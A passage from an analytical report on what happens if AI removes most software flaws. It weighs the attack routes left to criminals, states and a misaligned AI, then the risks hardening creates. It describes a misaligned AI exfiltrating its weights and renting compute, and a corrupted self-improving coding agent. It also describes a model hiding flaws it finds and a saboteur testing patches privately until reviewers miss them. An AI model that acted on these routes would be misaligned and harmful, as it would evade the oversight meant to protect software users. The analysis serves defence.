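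Figures for suppliers vary even more. Verizon found that an outside company was involved in 48% of breaches, while Mandiant attributes 5% of its cases to a break-in at another organisation. An intruder can steal a supplier's password or exploit a flaw in its software, so Verizon's 48% overlaps with the other routes and should not be added to the 31%.

### Whether criminals would switch methods

Removing every software flaw would prevent about three in ten breaches, by Verizon's figures, if no attacker switched to another route. It would also disrupt some attacks that begin with a stolen password, because intruders often need a flaw for a later step. Johnson reports that ransomware gangs mostly chose to disable the victim's detection software, often by exploiting flaws in drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a device.

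It is harder to estimate how many attackers would find another way in. Some seem to have done so after ToolShell, a wave of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint program in 2025. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that exploits rose to 62% of Cisco Talos's cases during that wave, then fell to 18% by early 2026. Talos attributes the fall to emergency patches and better detection. Phishing became the most common way in, at over a third of cases, and rose to over half in the next quarter, according to Talos's *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026).

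But phishing's share could have risen without any gang changing its methods. Suppose Talos had 100 cases at the peak, of which 62 began with an exploit and 38 began in other ways. If exploits then fell to 18% of the total while the other 38 cases stayed the same, about 46 cases would be left. The other routes' share would have risen from 38% to 82% with no change in their number. Without the number of cases, the shares can't show how much switching took place.

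Beazley's figures allow a rough estimate of the numbers. Reported ransomware incidents rose by 38% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the share that began with a stolen password fell from 67% to 47% and the share that began with an exploit rose from 14% to 28%. For every 100 incidents in the second quarter there were 138 in the third:

| Entry route | Second quarter | Third quarter |
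|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 67 | 65 |
| Exploited flaw | 14 | 39 |

Gangs apparently kept using stolen passwords as much as before and added attacks that exploited software flaws. If so, removing those flaws would prevent many of the added attacks, rather than lead gangs to carry them out with stolen passwords. The data cover one quarter at one company, and the estimate assumes that incidents with a known entry route are typical of the rest.

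Attacks on large companies that already patch well better show what criminals do when flaws are scarce. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), by a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, describes deceiving employees and bribing insiders as often the only way into such networks. In one case, the Medusa gang, which had previously attacked whoever happened to be vulnerable, offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access through his work computer.

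These methods cost more per victim, which limits who is worth attacking. Coveware found that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, and that the average payment was about $377,000. A break-in was therefore worth around $87,000 on average:

23% × $377,000 ≈ $87,000

The median payment was only $140,000, which makes a break-in worth about $32,000 at the same payment rate. If getting in by deception or bribery cost $50,000 per success, a gang would still profit at the average payment but lose money at the median. Coveware expects this pressure to push gangs toward large companies, although these increasingly refuse to pay. Small companies might gain the most from a world without software flaws.

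AI could bring the cost of deception back down. Gangs that make fake calls now need people who speak the victim's language well and can improvise, and AI models may soon do this cheaply. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the typical success rate was also 40% higher for phone calls and text messages than for email.

Criminals would find it harder to replace attacks that hit many victims at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P gang buys a zero-day in widely used business software, breaks into as many copies as it can before anyone notices, and then extorts each victim separately. A criminal who tricks staff by phone has to do so at each company, whereas an exploit works on every machine with the flaw. Criminals could still reach many victims through software suppliers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026)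 reports that intruders steal suppliers' access tokens (digital passes that let one service use another) and use them to enter customers' systems.

Criminals can also buy stolen passwords and use them to log in. Malicious programs called "infostealers" collect the passwords saved on a computer, which brokers then package and sell. Many people install an infostealer themselves, thinking it is something useful, so the thief doesn't need a software flaw. Among ransomware victims in Verizon's data whose passwords had leaked before the attack, half had a leak within the preceding 95 days.

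Little would change for some gangs, because they exploit no flaw in their victims' defenses. In October 2026, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* warned senior partners at American law firms that several groups were phoning them directly, using numbers from the firms' websites. Coveware forecast that most of the 100 largest firms would be affected. Coveware admits it is trying to frighten its readers, and it sells help to victims, so the forecast needs some caution, but the method is well documented.

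Defenders can also limit attacks that don't rely on software flaws. Beazley Security thinks three measures would have stopped most of the login-based attacks it handled in the third quarter. One is passkeys, which let a device prove its owner's identity cryptographically, so there is no password to steal. The others are accepting logins only from company-managed devices and blocking a sign-in method that lets a victim approve an attacker's login by mistake.

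Like patches, these measures reach users slowly. Verizon studied suppliers whose cloud accounts lacked proper multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 23% of them had completely fixed the problem. For weak passwords and wrong permissions, it took almost eight months to fix half of all cases.

### What states would still be able to do

Intelligence services can use every method that criminals use, and they have the resources to spend months on one target. Johnson describes long intrusions into telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and similar groups. These groups routinely get in by using valid passwords and by exploiting a flaw, known since 2023, in the control pages of network equipment. They then create high-privilege accounts, switch off logging and copy traffic using the equipment's own features.

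Without the flaw, these groups would have to rely on passwords. Those would still work at the companies Johnson describes, which required only a password to log in. Once logged in, the intruders could use the equipment as its administrators do. Volt Typhoon would lose many of its hijacked routers, though not those whose owners had kept a default password.

Real credentials also make spies hard to detect. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that some intruders stay for more than a year, often by favoring legitimate logins over custom malware. In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intrusion went undetected for 122 days.

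**Insiders.** A state can recruit an employee or get its own agent hired. Insiders accounted for 6% of Mandiant's cases, and most of them were North Koreans who had got remote IT jobs under false identities. They too went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Their employers had given them an account and usually a laptop, so they didn't have to break in. Better checks on new employees and limits on what each employee can access would help.

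**Tampering with software.** The best-known attempt to plant a flaw in open-source code came to light in 2024. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. The attack took more than two years:

1. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send the project useful changes.
2. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually became a maintainer.
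3. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. One of the steps that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code, where reviewers would normally look.
4. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of XZ Utils. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on such a machine without logging in.
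5. In March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings.

The malicious versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, so the backdoor probably did little harm. If it had gone unnoticed, it could have been on a large share of the world's servers within a few months. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though the patience and skill involved suggest a state was responsible.

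Repairing every existing flaw would not stop somebody from adding a new one. Rewriting XZ Utils in Rust would have done little to prevent its backdoor, which was deliberate and didn't depend on a memory error. A proof could have exposed the backdoor, but only if the specification ruled out such behavior and the proof covered the program that users installed. A simpler defense is to build the release package automatically from the public source and have an AI model or a person examine every difference between the two.

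The XZ backdoor also differs from an ordinary flaw in that only the holder of a secret key could use it. EternalBlue, by contrast, worked for anyone who had a copy. Finding the backdoor would have closed a way in for only one attacker, since criminals and other states could not have used it.

**Legal pressure.** A government can order a company in its jurisdiction to hand over data or weaken a product. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. In response, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new customers in Britain. An agency that could no longer exploit software flaws would have more reason to ask for such orders. A company that doesn't hold the keys to its customers' encrypted data has less readable data to hand over, unless the law forces it to change the product's design.

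**Physical access.** In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague in a car full of equipment for attacking Wi-Fi networks. Agents can also steal a laptop, attach a recording device to a keyboard or intercept equipment on its way to a customer. Flawless software would keep a thief from getting past the encryption on a locked laptop, but it couldn't detect a camera pointed at the keys.

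All these methods expose people to arrest and take a long time to prepare. A state could use them against a ministry or a weapons company, but not against 10,000 organisations in a weekend. Without software flaws, states would probably have to choose their targets more carefully, but they would keep much of their ability to reach the ones that matter most to them. The assumption that the remaining routes are not worth the effort and risk is therefore weakest for states.

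### A misaligned AI outside the network, or already inside

The effect of hardening on a misaligned AI depends on whether the AI starts outside or inside an organisation. An AI outside has to get in, as a human intruder would. One that the organisation already uses may have an account, money to spend and access to the organisation's code.

Removing flaws would take away the route that current models are most obviously good at using when attacking from outside. In one intrusion that Beazley Security investigated, an attacker's AI agents did most of the work. They tried several flaws until one let them in, then moved to other machines and copied out sensitive data. None of the techniques were new. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic also gained access to outside organisations' real systems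 during security tests in 2026.

An AI outside a company could still use methods that work by phone, email or payment. It could persuade an employee to help, with or without revealing that it was an AI, or buy a stolen password. Unlike a state, it could not force the company to obey a legal order, and it would need a human helper to enter a building. It might be better than people at persuasion, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once and learn from the failures. But each attempt would give somebody a chance to report it.

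An AI agent that writes software for a company needs to read its code, run programs and often connect to its databases. Johnson describes a person with similar access, who got a job at a company with false credentials and then installed AI coding tools, including Claude Code. Investigators found no evidence of theft, but the employee could have used these tools to automate harmful actions inside the company. A misaligned agent would be in the same position, except that the company would have installed it deliberately.

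METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied whether AI could already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* is about this study.

Repairing flaws does little to restrain an AI agent that misuses access it already has. Companies need to limit each agent's access to what its task requires, have a person approve large payments and important changes, and keep records that the agent can't alter. Hardening makes those limits more reliable. The red team on DARPA's quadcopter couldn't break out of a partition enforced by seL4, a verified kernel. An agent confined the same way should also be unable to get out, though it could still send whatever the partition's connections allow.

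A misaligned AI may also be able to buy what it wants. If it has a budget or earns money from paid work, it can rent servers, buy data or hire people. Each transaction may be legal, and the seller has no break-in to detect. So the claim that all attackers depend on software flaws is fairly accurate for an AI that wants a company's secrets and is outside that company, but mostly wrong for an AI that is already inside or only needs to buy things.

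### Computing power as a target

An attacker may want a machine for its computing power instead of the data on it. Criminals use hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency or to disguise where their traffic comes from. A misaligned AI that had copied its weights out of the company that built it would need computers to run on.

The weights determine how much memory it needs. Suppose a model has 320 billion parameters and stores each in one byte. The weights then take up

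320 billion × 1 byte = 320 gigabytes

The model's weights have to be in fast memory, because the processor reads a large part of them for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. Reading them from an ordinary disk would be far too slow. The table gives typical memory sizes and the number of devices needed to hold the weights alone, not counting the model's working data.

| Device | Memory | Devices for 320 GB |
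|---|---|---|
| Home router | 0.5 GB | 640 |
| Laptop | 16 GB | 20 |
| Good graphics card for games | 24 GB | 14 |
| Nvidia H100, a data-center AI chip | 80 GB | 4 |

Routers have little memory, but they are useful for sending traffic because passing on a message takes hardly any. Running a model on 640 of them would be hopeless, since their processors are also very slow.

Twenty laptops could hold the weights in principle, if their owners weren't using the memory for anything else. But each token has to pass through the model's layers in order. If each laptop holds a twentieth of the layers and a message between two laptops takes 30 milliseconds, one token takes at least

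20 × 30 ms = 600 ms

A 1,000-token answer would take ten minutes even if the calculations took no time, and it would stop whenever somebody closed a laptop. Chips in the same data center exchange data thousands of times faster.

Hijacked computers can still be useful for AI. The group of laptops could work on many answers at once, which would raise its total output without making any one answer faster. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. A much smaller model fits on one laptop and might be good enough for simple fraud. Some expensive desktop computers have enough memory for the whole 320 GB. Still, an attacker who wants to run many copies of a large model will look for data-center chips, which can be obtained in three main ways.

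**Stolen cloud accounts.** An intruder takes over a customer's account and rents servers at the customer's expense. Only 6% of cloud break-ins began with an exploit, so fixing every software flaw would not have prevented the initial entry in the other 94%. In those cases, intruders used deception or stolen passwords, or came in through another company (17% of break-ins) or insiders (14%). Thieves also look for logins to AI services. Johnson describes a malicious program on a Mac that searched for Claude Code credentials. Stolen accounts don't usually last, because large bills attract attention. Cloud companies can help by limiting how many AI chips a new or normally quiet account may rent, and by asking the customer to confirm a sudden increase.

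**Rented servers.** An attacker can open an account with a cloud company and pay for servers. A criminal who wants an AI model without supervision can do this today with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. If a data-center chip costs $3 an hour, a server with eight chips, enough for the model and its working data, costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. A ransom of $140,000, Coveware's median, would pay for eight months. No patch can prevent the rental, because the attacker doesn't break into the cloud company.

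**Breaking into a data center.** An intruder who controlled the software that assigns work to chips might be able to use thousands of them without paying. This is the hardest of the three, and the one that hardening affects most. Large data centers are few, and their owners can afford to fix flaws quickly and verify the most important code. The intruder would also have to hide the use of expensive chips that the owner wants to keep busy with paying customers. An employee with high privileges or an administrator's stolen password could still help the intruder.

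Checking cloud customers would probably do more than patching ordinary computers to stop a misaligned AI from finding somewhere to run, because the model could run on cloud servers but hardly on laptops or routers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

Such checks have an obvious weakness, because the attacker needs only one provider that doesn't make them properly. Suppose there are 100 providers, and each has a 95% chance of turning away a customer with a false identity. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one accepts is

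1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Checks on customers are unlikely to stop someone from renting one server. They could do more to stop someone from renting 10,000 chips, since few companies have that many to rent and regulators could supervise those companies closely. But an attacker could split a large order among many small accounts, so providers would have to compare information about suspicious customers, which raises privacy concerns.

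Checks also don't catch a stolen account, whose real owner has already passed them, or a person who rents servers on the AI's behalf. They matter only after the weights have left the AI company. Preventing the theft depends on that company's own security, including its software, its employees' logins and the permissions it gives its models.

### What hardening closes, narrows and leaves open

The table shows the best case, in which every program, including those on old devices, loses its flaws at once. "Closes" means the route disappears, "narrows" means it works less often or takes more effort, and "leaves open" means it is almost unaffected. A dash means the attacker is unlikely to have the route. Misaligned AI has separate columns for a system outside the organisation and for one that already has accounts, code access and money.

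| Route | Criminals | States | Misaligned AI outside | Misaligned AI inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting existing flaws | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes |
| Stolen passwords | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Deception and persuasion | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Bribed or planted insiders | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open (the AI is itself an insider) |
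| Access through suppliers | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Adding a flaw as a trusted contributor | Narrows, if checks continue | Narrows, if checks continue | Narrows, if checks continue | Narrows, if checks continue |
| Legal pressure on companies | – | Leaves open | – | – |
| Physical access | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows (needs a human helper) | Narrows (needs a human helper) |
| Hijacked routers for sending traffic | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
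| Computing power from stolen cloud accounts | Narrows slightly | Narrows slightly | Narrows slightly | Narrows slightly |
| Computing power from rented servers | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Computing power from a data-center break-in | Narrows greatly | Narrows greatly | Narrows greatly | Narrows, unless the AI already has access there |

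## Risks created by the hardening itself

Removing the flaws from most of the world's software would require giving a few AI models, scanning services and update systems access to most of it. A mistake or break-in at one of them could then affect more machines than most attackers ever reach. The size of this risk depends largely on whether anyone can check the work.

### Monoculture

In a common-mode failure, one fault disables many systems at once. A shared defense can cause such a failure if many machines run the same faulty component, something triggers the fault on all of them at about the same time, and their owners have nothing to fall back on.

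The best-known warning about such failures is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States, so a worm that worked on one computer would work on nearly all of them. A spare server protects a company against random faults, because two servers rarely break down on the same day, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they share. *CyberInsecurity* recommended running different systems to limit that kind of damage.

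Geer lost his job at a consulting company after the paper appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years later, Microsoft announced some artificial diversity for Windows Vista. The system would place parts of a program at different memory addresses on different machines, so an exploit relying on a fixed address would often fail. This makes memory errors harder to exploit but does nothing about logic errors.

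One flaw can affect every machine running the same code. An analyst quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* objected that any popular system attracts attackers, so monoculture is not the cause. Popularity may explain why people found so many flaws in Windows, but it doesn't reduce the number of machines each flaw can affect.

Hardening adds to the software monoculture when it replaces many different things with one, such as a single security product or a single AI that writes the code. Repairing a shared library doesn't have this effect, because the machines already have the library in common. Every server that received the Heartbleed fix, for example, was already running OpenSSL.

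### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for intruders. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, and the company often sends it small files describing new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file that crashed the machines that received it. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million devices.

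The cause, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), was a memory error similar to Heartbleed. Files of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Every test and every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it, and nobody noticed the mismatch for months. The July 19 file required a particular value, so Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker was also built to expect 21 values, so it had approved the file.

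Writing Falcon in Rust might not have prevented the outage. Rust would have stopped the program at the bad read, but stopping code inside the kernel can also crash the machine unless the programmers have planned for it.

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Disruptions at a quarter of Fortune 500 companies cost them an estimated $5.4 billion, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Fortune (2024) reported that the airline expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews.

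*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Someone had to repair each crashed computer in person. The researchers detected outages by checking whether hospital systems responded over the internet, so they could not measure harm to patients.

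Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, which supports Geer's argument for diversity. A staged release would also have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, but it sent these small files to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

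Staging an update delays protection for the users who receive it later. A delay of a few hours is usually acceptable, since even the quick attack on marimo came 9 hours after the flaw was announced, but a week may be too long. Staging also works much better against accidents than against sabotage, because an attacker who had taken over an update system could send malicious code that did nothing until it had reached every machine.

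### One AI author for many programs

Thousands of programmers wrote the libraries in use today, and their mistakes are only partly alike. If a single AI model repaired or translated most of those libraries, any mistake it tended to make could appear in all the ones it changed.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defense program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, which wrote the program in three languages. It kept the 48 versions that passed a first screening and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous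 parts of the specification, which might mislead people too.

The researchers also combined the versions in threes and let the majority decide each answer. This cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. With independent failures, the chance that at least two of three versions fail on the same input would be roughly

3 × (387 / 1,000,000)² ≈ 0.00000045

or less than one failure per million. So voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, when independence would have removed nearly all of them.

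*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with 12 models and 224 short programming problems. A vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using a different model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Companies that use AI to rewrite important code could therefore reduce shared mistakes by using several unrelated models, though many would remain.

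### Thompson's compiler

A deliberate flaw is harder to deal with than a mistake, because its author can hide it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an extreme case involving a compiler for Unix, the operating system he had helped create:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have seen this.
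2. He added another change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. He compiled this version once, then deleted both changes from the source code.

The source code was now clean, but the compiler in use still contained the backdoor and added it to any new compiler built from that source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who build it with untrusted tools.

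People use coding models to build software, and nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from its weights. AI systems now also help build their successors. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude Code writes much of the code for its own later versions, with human review.

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could corrupt this kind of loop. They used three experimental coding agents that improve themselves by changing their own tools or instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. They tampered with the practice tasks the agents used to measure their progress. In the most successful runs, the resulting agents left out a basic security check in all 30 answers to ordinary tasks, while agents that had practised on clean tasks never left it out.

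Not every attempt worked, and one of the three agents became vulnerable only after the researchers changed its built-in instructions. But the corruption was hard to remove. Neither further practice on clean tasks nor a general test of secure coding helped. Only tasks designed to counter this particular flaw had an effect, and they fully removed it from just one agent. In another agent, three AI reviewers with different instructions had approved the harmful change because it raised the agent's score.

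An ordinary code scanner could find the software flaws in this study. The experiment also concerns an outside attacker, so it isn't evidence that any model has hidden goals of its own. But a misaligned model with such goals would have an unusual opportunity if people asked it to harden the world's software. Without adding any flaws, it could report nearly all the ones it found and omit a few, and the omissions would look like ordinary misses.

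### Checking work by an untrusted author

AI reviewers will miss some of the same bad patches, so adding reviewers helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Three independent reviewers that each miss 20% of bad patches would all miss only 0.8% (0.2³). In forecasting, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not be much better, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

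Those two studies probably exaggerate the problem for code review. When something unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard.

Even independent reviewers may not stop a determined saboteur. If it can run the same reviewers in private, it can try many versions of a bad patch and submit one that they all miss. With a 0.8% chance per version and 500 independent tries, it succeeds with probability

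1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 98%

Review by unrelated models therefore protects mainly against mistakes. Defenders can strengthen it by choosing the reviewers after the patch arrives and including some that outsiders cannot run. The review works better against a model that conceals flaws, because only one of the other models has to find and report each flaw.

Running different versions of a program on different machines prevents one bad version from disabling them all, but it also creates more versions to get wrong. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious flaw. With ten independent versions spread evenly across the machines, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 5%, though each flaw affects only a tenth of the machines. Diversity therefore helps to prevent a worldwide failure, but it also helps an attacker who only needs to break into one machine and doesn't care which.

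Running three versions of a program side by side and taking a vote is expensive, and it protects only against wrong results. If a saboteur wrote one version, the other two can outvote its wrong results, but they cannot stop it from secretly copying data to someone else.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program, bit for bit. Users can then detect a program that somebody altered after the source code was published, which makes an attack like the one on XZ Utils harder. But if everyone uses a compiler that inserts a backdoor, as Thompson's did, their builds will all match and all contain the backdoor.

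Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to detect a compiler backdoor that is missing from the compiler's source code. A defender first compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave exactly like the suspect compiler, although its machine code is different. The defender then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built with itself, the output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If the suspect compiler contains such a backdoor, the two will differ. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, one of which was malicious, and proved mathematically that it works under stated assumptions.

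This works even against a capable attacker, because the attacker would also have to corrupt the unrelated compiler without knowing which one the defender will choose. But it shows only that a program matches its source code. An AI author can put a subtle flaw in the source code itself, and both methods would reproduce it. Neither method can reveal what a model intends, because a model's weights come from training and have no readable source code to compare them with.

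**Proofs.** Defenders can check a proof without trusting its author, so proofs are the strongest of the four protections against a capable adversary, but only for the properties in the specification. If the same AI writes both the program and the specification, it can leave out the property it intends to violate, so people or unrelated systems need to check the specification. The proof checker is also a compiled program, so a compromised compiler could corrupt it, which is Thompson's problem on a smaller scale. Proof checkers are small enough that defenders can write several independently and use Wheeler's method to test the compilers that build them.

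### Lists of unfixed flaws

Scanning software in bulk produces long lists of flaws that nobody has repaired yet. At least 5,380 of the findings that outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November 2026 still had no known fix, although some were duplicates or minor bugs.

A thief who copied this list would learn where each flaw is and might also get the inputs that trigger it. If 1% of the 5,380 flaws were good enough for a serious attack, the thief would have about 54 zero-days. The private group in RAND's study collected just over 200 exploits in 14 years. At the recent pace of repairs, many of the stolen flaws would stay usable for years.

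Such thefts have happened on a smaller scale. Mozilla disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had got into its private bug database with a password that an authorised user had reused on another website. The intruder read 185 private reports, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those, but the intruder used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users. The Shadow Brokers' leak of the NSA's tools did far more damage, partly because it included finished exploits.

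The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger would not help a thief, but Anthropic also has the details of the flaws, and for many of them so do a review firm and the program's maintainers. Any intelligence service would want access to a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle, which would hold details of many flaws in one place.

Organisations that hold lists of unpatched flaws can store the inputs that trigger the flaws separately and delete details once users have installed the fix. They can also keep the lists short by scanning only as fast as maintainers can repair what is found. But scanning more slowly leaves flaws for attackers to find with their own models. It makes sense to start with projects that have people ready to make repairs, although this favours projects that are already well staffed.

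### Governments that keep flaws

Some governments want certain software flaws to stay unfixed. When an American agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's makers or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, a board from about ten departments and agencies considers how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it would be to the government. The rules favor disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy, and every year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

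The process has exceptions, such as flaws that an agency obtained under a confidentiality agreement. It is also hard to judge from outside, because the government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it kept. The process examines flaws one by one, so it could also struggle if agencies began finding thousands with AI.

Hardening affects agencies' decisions about whether to disclose software flaws in two opposite ways. Others become more likely to rediscover a flaw, which strengthens the case for disclosing it. But in his essay for CSO, Schneier expects that the flaws left after AI has found the easy ones will become more valuable, and that attackers will look for ones nobody else can find. An agency with only a few left would be more reluctant to disclose one.

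An agency may also be tempted to use flaws that others reported for repair. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, which could give its intelligence services time to use them before a fix exists. Researchers may worry about an American clearinghouse for the same reason. A binding rule barring intelligence agencies from seeing or using reports sent in for repair would give researchers more reason to take part, at least if outsiders could check that the agencies obeyed it.

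### Who gets the best models

Most hospitals, schools and small companies are not part of Project Glasswing, though attackers with weaker AI can still target them.

The case for restricting access is that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A few months of exclusive access lets defenders repair some flaws first. Restrictions still keep some abilities from attackers, because open-weight models are further behind at writing difficult exploits than at finding flaws.

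Zhuo and colleagues argue that such controls cannot last. A restricted model can leak, or someone else can build a similar one, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with a little more training. Restrictions also affect honest defenders such as Madhavapeddy, who had to turn to an open-weight model that an attacker could have used just as easily.

Restricting access to an AI model hurts a small hospital less when the flaws are in widely used software. If a large company uses the model to repair OpenSSL, the hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update. But nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to examine the hospital's own settings or the program it uses to schedule operations. To check those, the hospital needs a tool of its own or help from somebody with access to one.

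Defenders don't necessarily need unrestricted access to a strong model. An AI company can run the scan itself, check that the customer owns the system, and return repairs without working exploits. This lets more defenders benefit from the model, but they have to show the company their code and its weaknesses, which creates another list of vulnerabilities that attackers would want to steal.

Zhuo and colleagues propose that vetted defenders develop AI agents that can attack, but run them only in isolated practice networks where auditors record what they do. The defenders would then use what these agents learn to train defense-only agents. Keeping attack skills out of the second group may be hard, because proving that a flaw is real usually requires an input that triggers it, which is often the first step toward an exploit.
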